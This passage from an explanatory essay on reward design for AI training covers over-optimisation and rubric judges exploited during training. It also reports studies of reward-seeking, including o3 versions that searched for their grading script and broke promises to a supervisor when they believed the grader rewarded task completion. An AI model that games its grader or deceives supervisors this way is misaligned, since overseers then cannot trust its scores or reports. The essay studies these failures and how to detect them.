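The random seed also affects these comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) repeated its training with three seeds. The model trained on F1 alone collapsed for about 60 steps with one seed and reached the top score, 0.352, with another. A study that ran each kind of training only once could have reported either result as typical.

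*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends a binary reward when the task is pass or fail and the model already succeeds sometimes, and a graded reward when the designer can measure partial quality. It warns that this measure must be close to the real goal. By that standard, a graded reward suits energy consumption, because a meter can detect small improvements. A few broad levels are safer for qualities like considerateness, where a judge's fine distinctions may be mostly noise. Both suggestions are inferred from other kinds of task, since all of these studies except the one on empathy tested their models mainly on questions with checkable answers.

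### When the score rises and quality falls

As training raises a score, true quality often rises at first, then levels off and finally falls, an effect researchers call over-optimisation. It happens because a learner can raise its score either by behaving better or by exploiting the judge's errors, and exploiting errors accounts for more of the gains once the easy improvements run out. Gao and colleagues studied the effect in 2023, using a second, "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), they found that training against an ordinary reward model beyond a certain point lowered the gold score.

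The same thing happens with rubrics. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong judge checking the criteria. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the same answers but played no part in training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected:

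| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of the apparent progress late in training with the weak judge was false. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

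The weak judge had looked much better before training, when it agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria and wrongly credited only 10.3%. The 10.3% covers all criteria and the 65% covers only new credits, so they aren't directly comparable. But the contrast shows why a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its accuracy during training, when training pushes the learner towards answers that the judge gets wrong.

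The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion (36%), gave credit for things an answer never stated (35%), or accepted something only loosely related (29%). A designer can make the first kind of mistake less likely by splitting criteria that have two parts. For example, the rubric for the driving dilemma has the criterion "explains which consideration matters more, and why", and a careless judge might credit an answer that gives no reason.

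A better judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves something out. Even with the strong judge, the panel using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

### Partial credit or a strict pass mark

Partial credit gives a learner more ways to cheat. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and the learner finds a phrase that fools the judge on one of them. With partial credit, the phrase adds 0.1 to a score out of 1. If an answer must meet all ten criteria to score anything, the phrase adds nothing unless the answer also satisfies the judge on the other nine.

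A strict pass mark also filters out random errors. Suppose an answer meets five of ten criteria, and the judge wrongly credits each unmet criterion 10% of the time. With partial credit, these errors raise the answer's score by 0.05 on average. The answer would pass the strict mark only if the judge wrongly credited all five unmet criteria, which would happen about once in 100,000 attempts if the errors were independent.

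A model that rarely passes learns little from pass-or-fail marks. If one answer in 1,000 passes, more than 99% of groups of eight answers contain no pass, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Models can also cheat on pass-or-fail tests, and a trick that passes earns the full reward. Programming tasks often use such tests, and models still cheat on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes versions of OpenAI's model o3 that frequently searched for the script that would grade them.

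A designer can keep partial credit while reducing the reward for tricks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at every training step, so a trick that fools the judge on one criterion gets no reward when that criterion is missing. The designer can also give partial credit only to answers that meet a few strict requirements, such as getting the facts right.

### Checks during and after training

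The most useful check during training is a second judge that doesn't affect the reward. *Rubric Dropout* uses a stronger judge from a different model family to grade the same answers every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's fall, the learner is probably exploiting the training judge. A fixed difference in strictness can't explain this, because it would only shift one judge's scores by a constant. The second judge can also be wrong. If both judges favour long answers, both sets of scores will rise as the answers get longer.

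Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the designer measures how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. As the model learns the criteria, the gap between the likelihoods with and without the rubric shrinks. In all four training runs, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at between 0.91 and 0.97. A designer could use it to decide when to stop training without paying for three judges.

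People should also compare behaviour from different stages of training without knowing which stage each example came from. Including a version from the middle helps, because a program that improved and then got worse may look the same at the end as at the start.

The designer should then check which criteria produced the gains. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria, and these are the shares of answers that meet them:

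| Criterion | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions everyone affected | 50% | 95% |
| Names the conflict between values | 45% | 85% |
| Gives practical advice | 65% | 70% |
| Gets the facts right | 80% | 70% |
| **Average** | **60%** | **80%** |

The average rises by 20 points, but nearly all of the gain comes from mentioning things, and the answers contain more errors than before.

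Finally, the designer can use tests that other people wrote for other purposes. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness and fairness, with criteria for a good response to each, and used them for 5% of a model's training. On new conversations of the same kind, the model scored 0.607, compared with 0.406 for a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. It also did better than that model on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations and significantly worse on only three. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points.

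This is good evidence that training on ethical criteria can improve behaviour well beyond what the criteria cover. In one version, the added conversations were only about health, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health.

### Models that learn to please their grader

A model may also do well on many tests because it has learned to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking differs from exploiting a flaw in a formula because the model has to represent the grader and act on its beliefs about it. Q-SOM can exploit such a flaw, but it can't seek reward in this sense because it has no concept of a grader.

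A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed. They took an early and a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented articles and memos describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task. This is how often they broke the promise:

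| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers would have shown the opposite pattern, because the leaders always preferred what the grader didn't. The late version was honest mainly when it believed the grader would reward honesty, so it would score well on an ordinary honesty test as long as it held that belief.

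The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate it by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. This was one person's course project, but it suggests that the effect depends on the model or how its developers trained it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during training. Varied training tasks may be one cause of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with further training, because following the grader's preferences scores well on many kinds of task. If a model gets 1,000 practice attempts across ten tasks, it has 100 attempts to learn what works in each. With 1,000 tasks, it has only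 one attempt at each, but it can practise guessing what the grader wants in all of them.

That would be awkward for a designer, because varied training is also the usual way to stop a model from learning tricks that work on only one kind of question. But real concern for other people also helps across many tasks, provided the graders reward it. Reward-seeking has the advantage only where graders reward something other than good behaviour, so variety is riskiest when the graders share flaws.

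### What the tests can't settle

The pairs test relies on cases where people agree, so it can't show whether a reward handles disputed cases well. A reward could rank every agreed pair correctly and still always give the top score to handing Sen's flute to the child who made it. Asking more people wouldn't help if they disagree about what matters. Tennant and colleagues write that moral alignment among humans is itself not a solved problem.

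A designer could use human behaviour as the standard. In 2000, Allen and colleagues proposed a comparative moral Turing test, in which judges read descriptions of a machine's and a person's actions, then say which of the two acted less morally. The machine passes if judges don't pick it significantly more often than the person. But people also make moral mistakes, and judges may not notice those that are common in their own society.

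These tests also can't show how much better a system could become. If people prefer a household's current behaviour to last month's, it has probably improved, but it may be stuck where small changes only make it worse, even though a larger change would make it better. The designer can train the program again from different starting points and ask people to compare the results. If they prefer one of the new programs, the old one had not found the best behaviour, but even if they don't, there may be a better one that no training run has reached.
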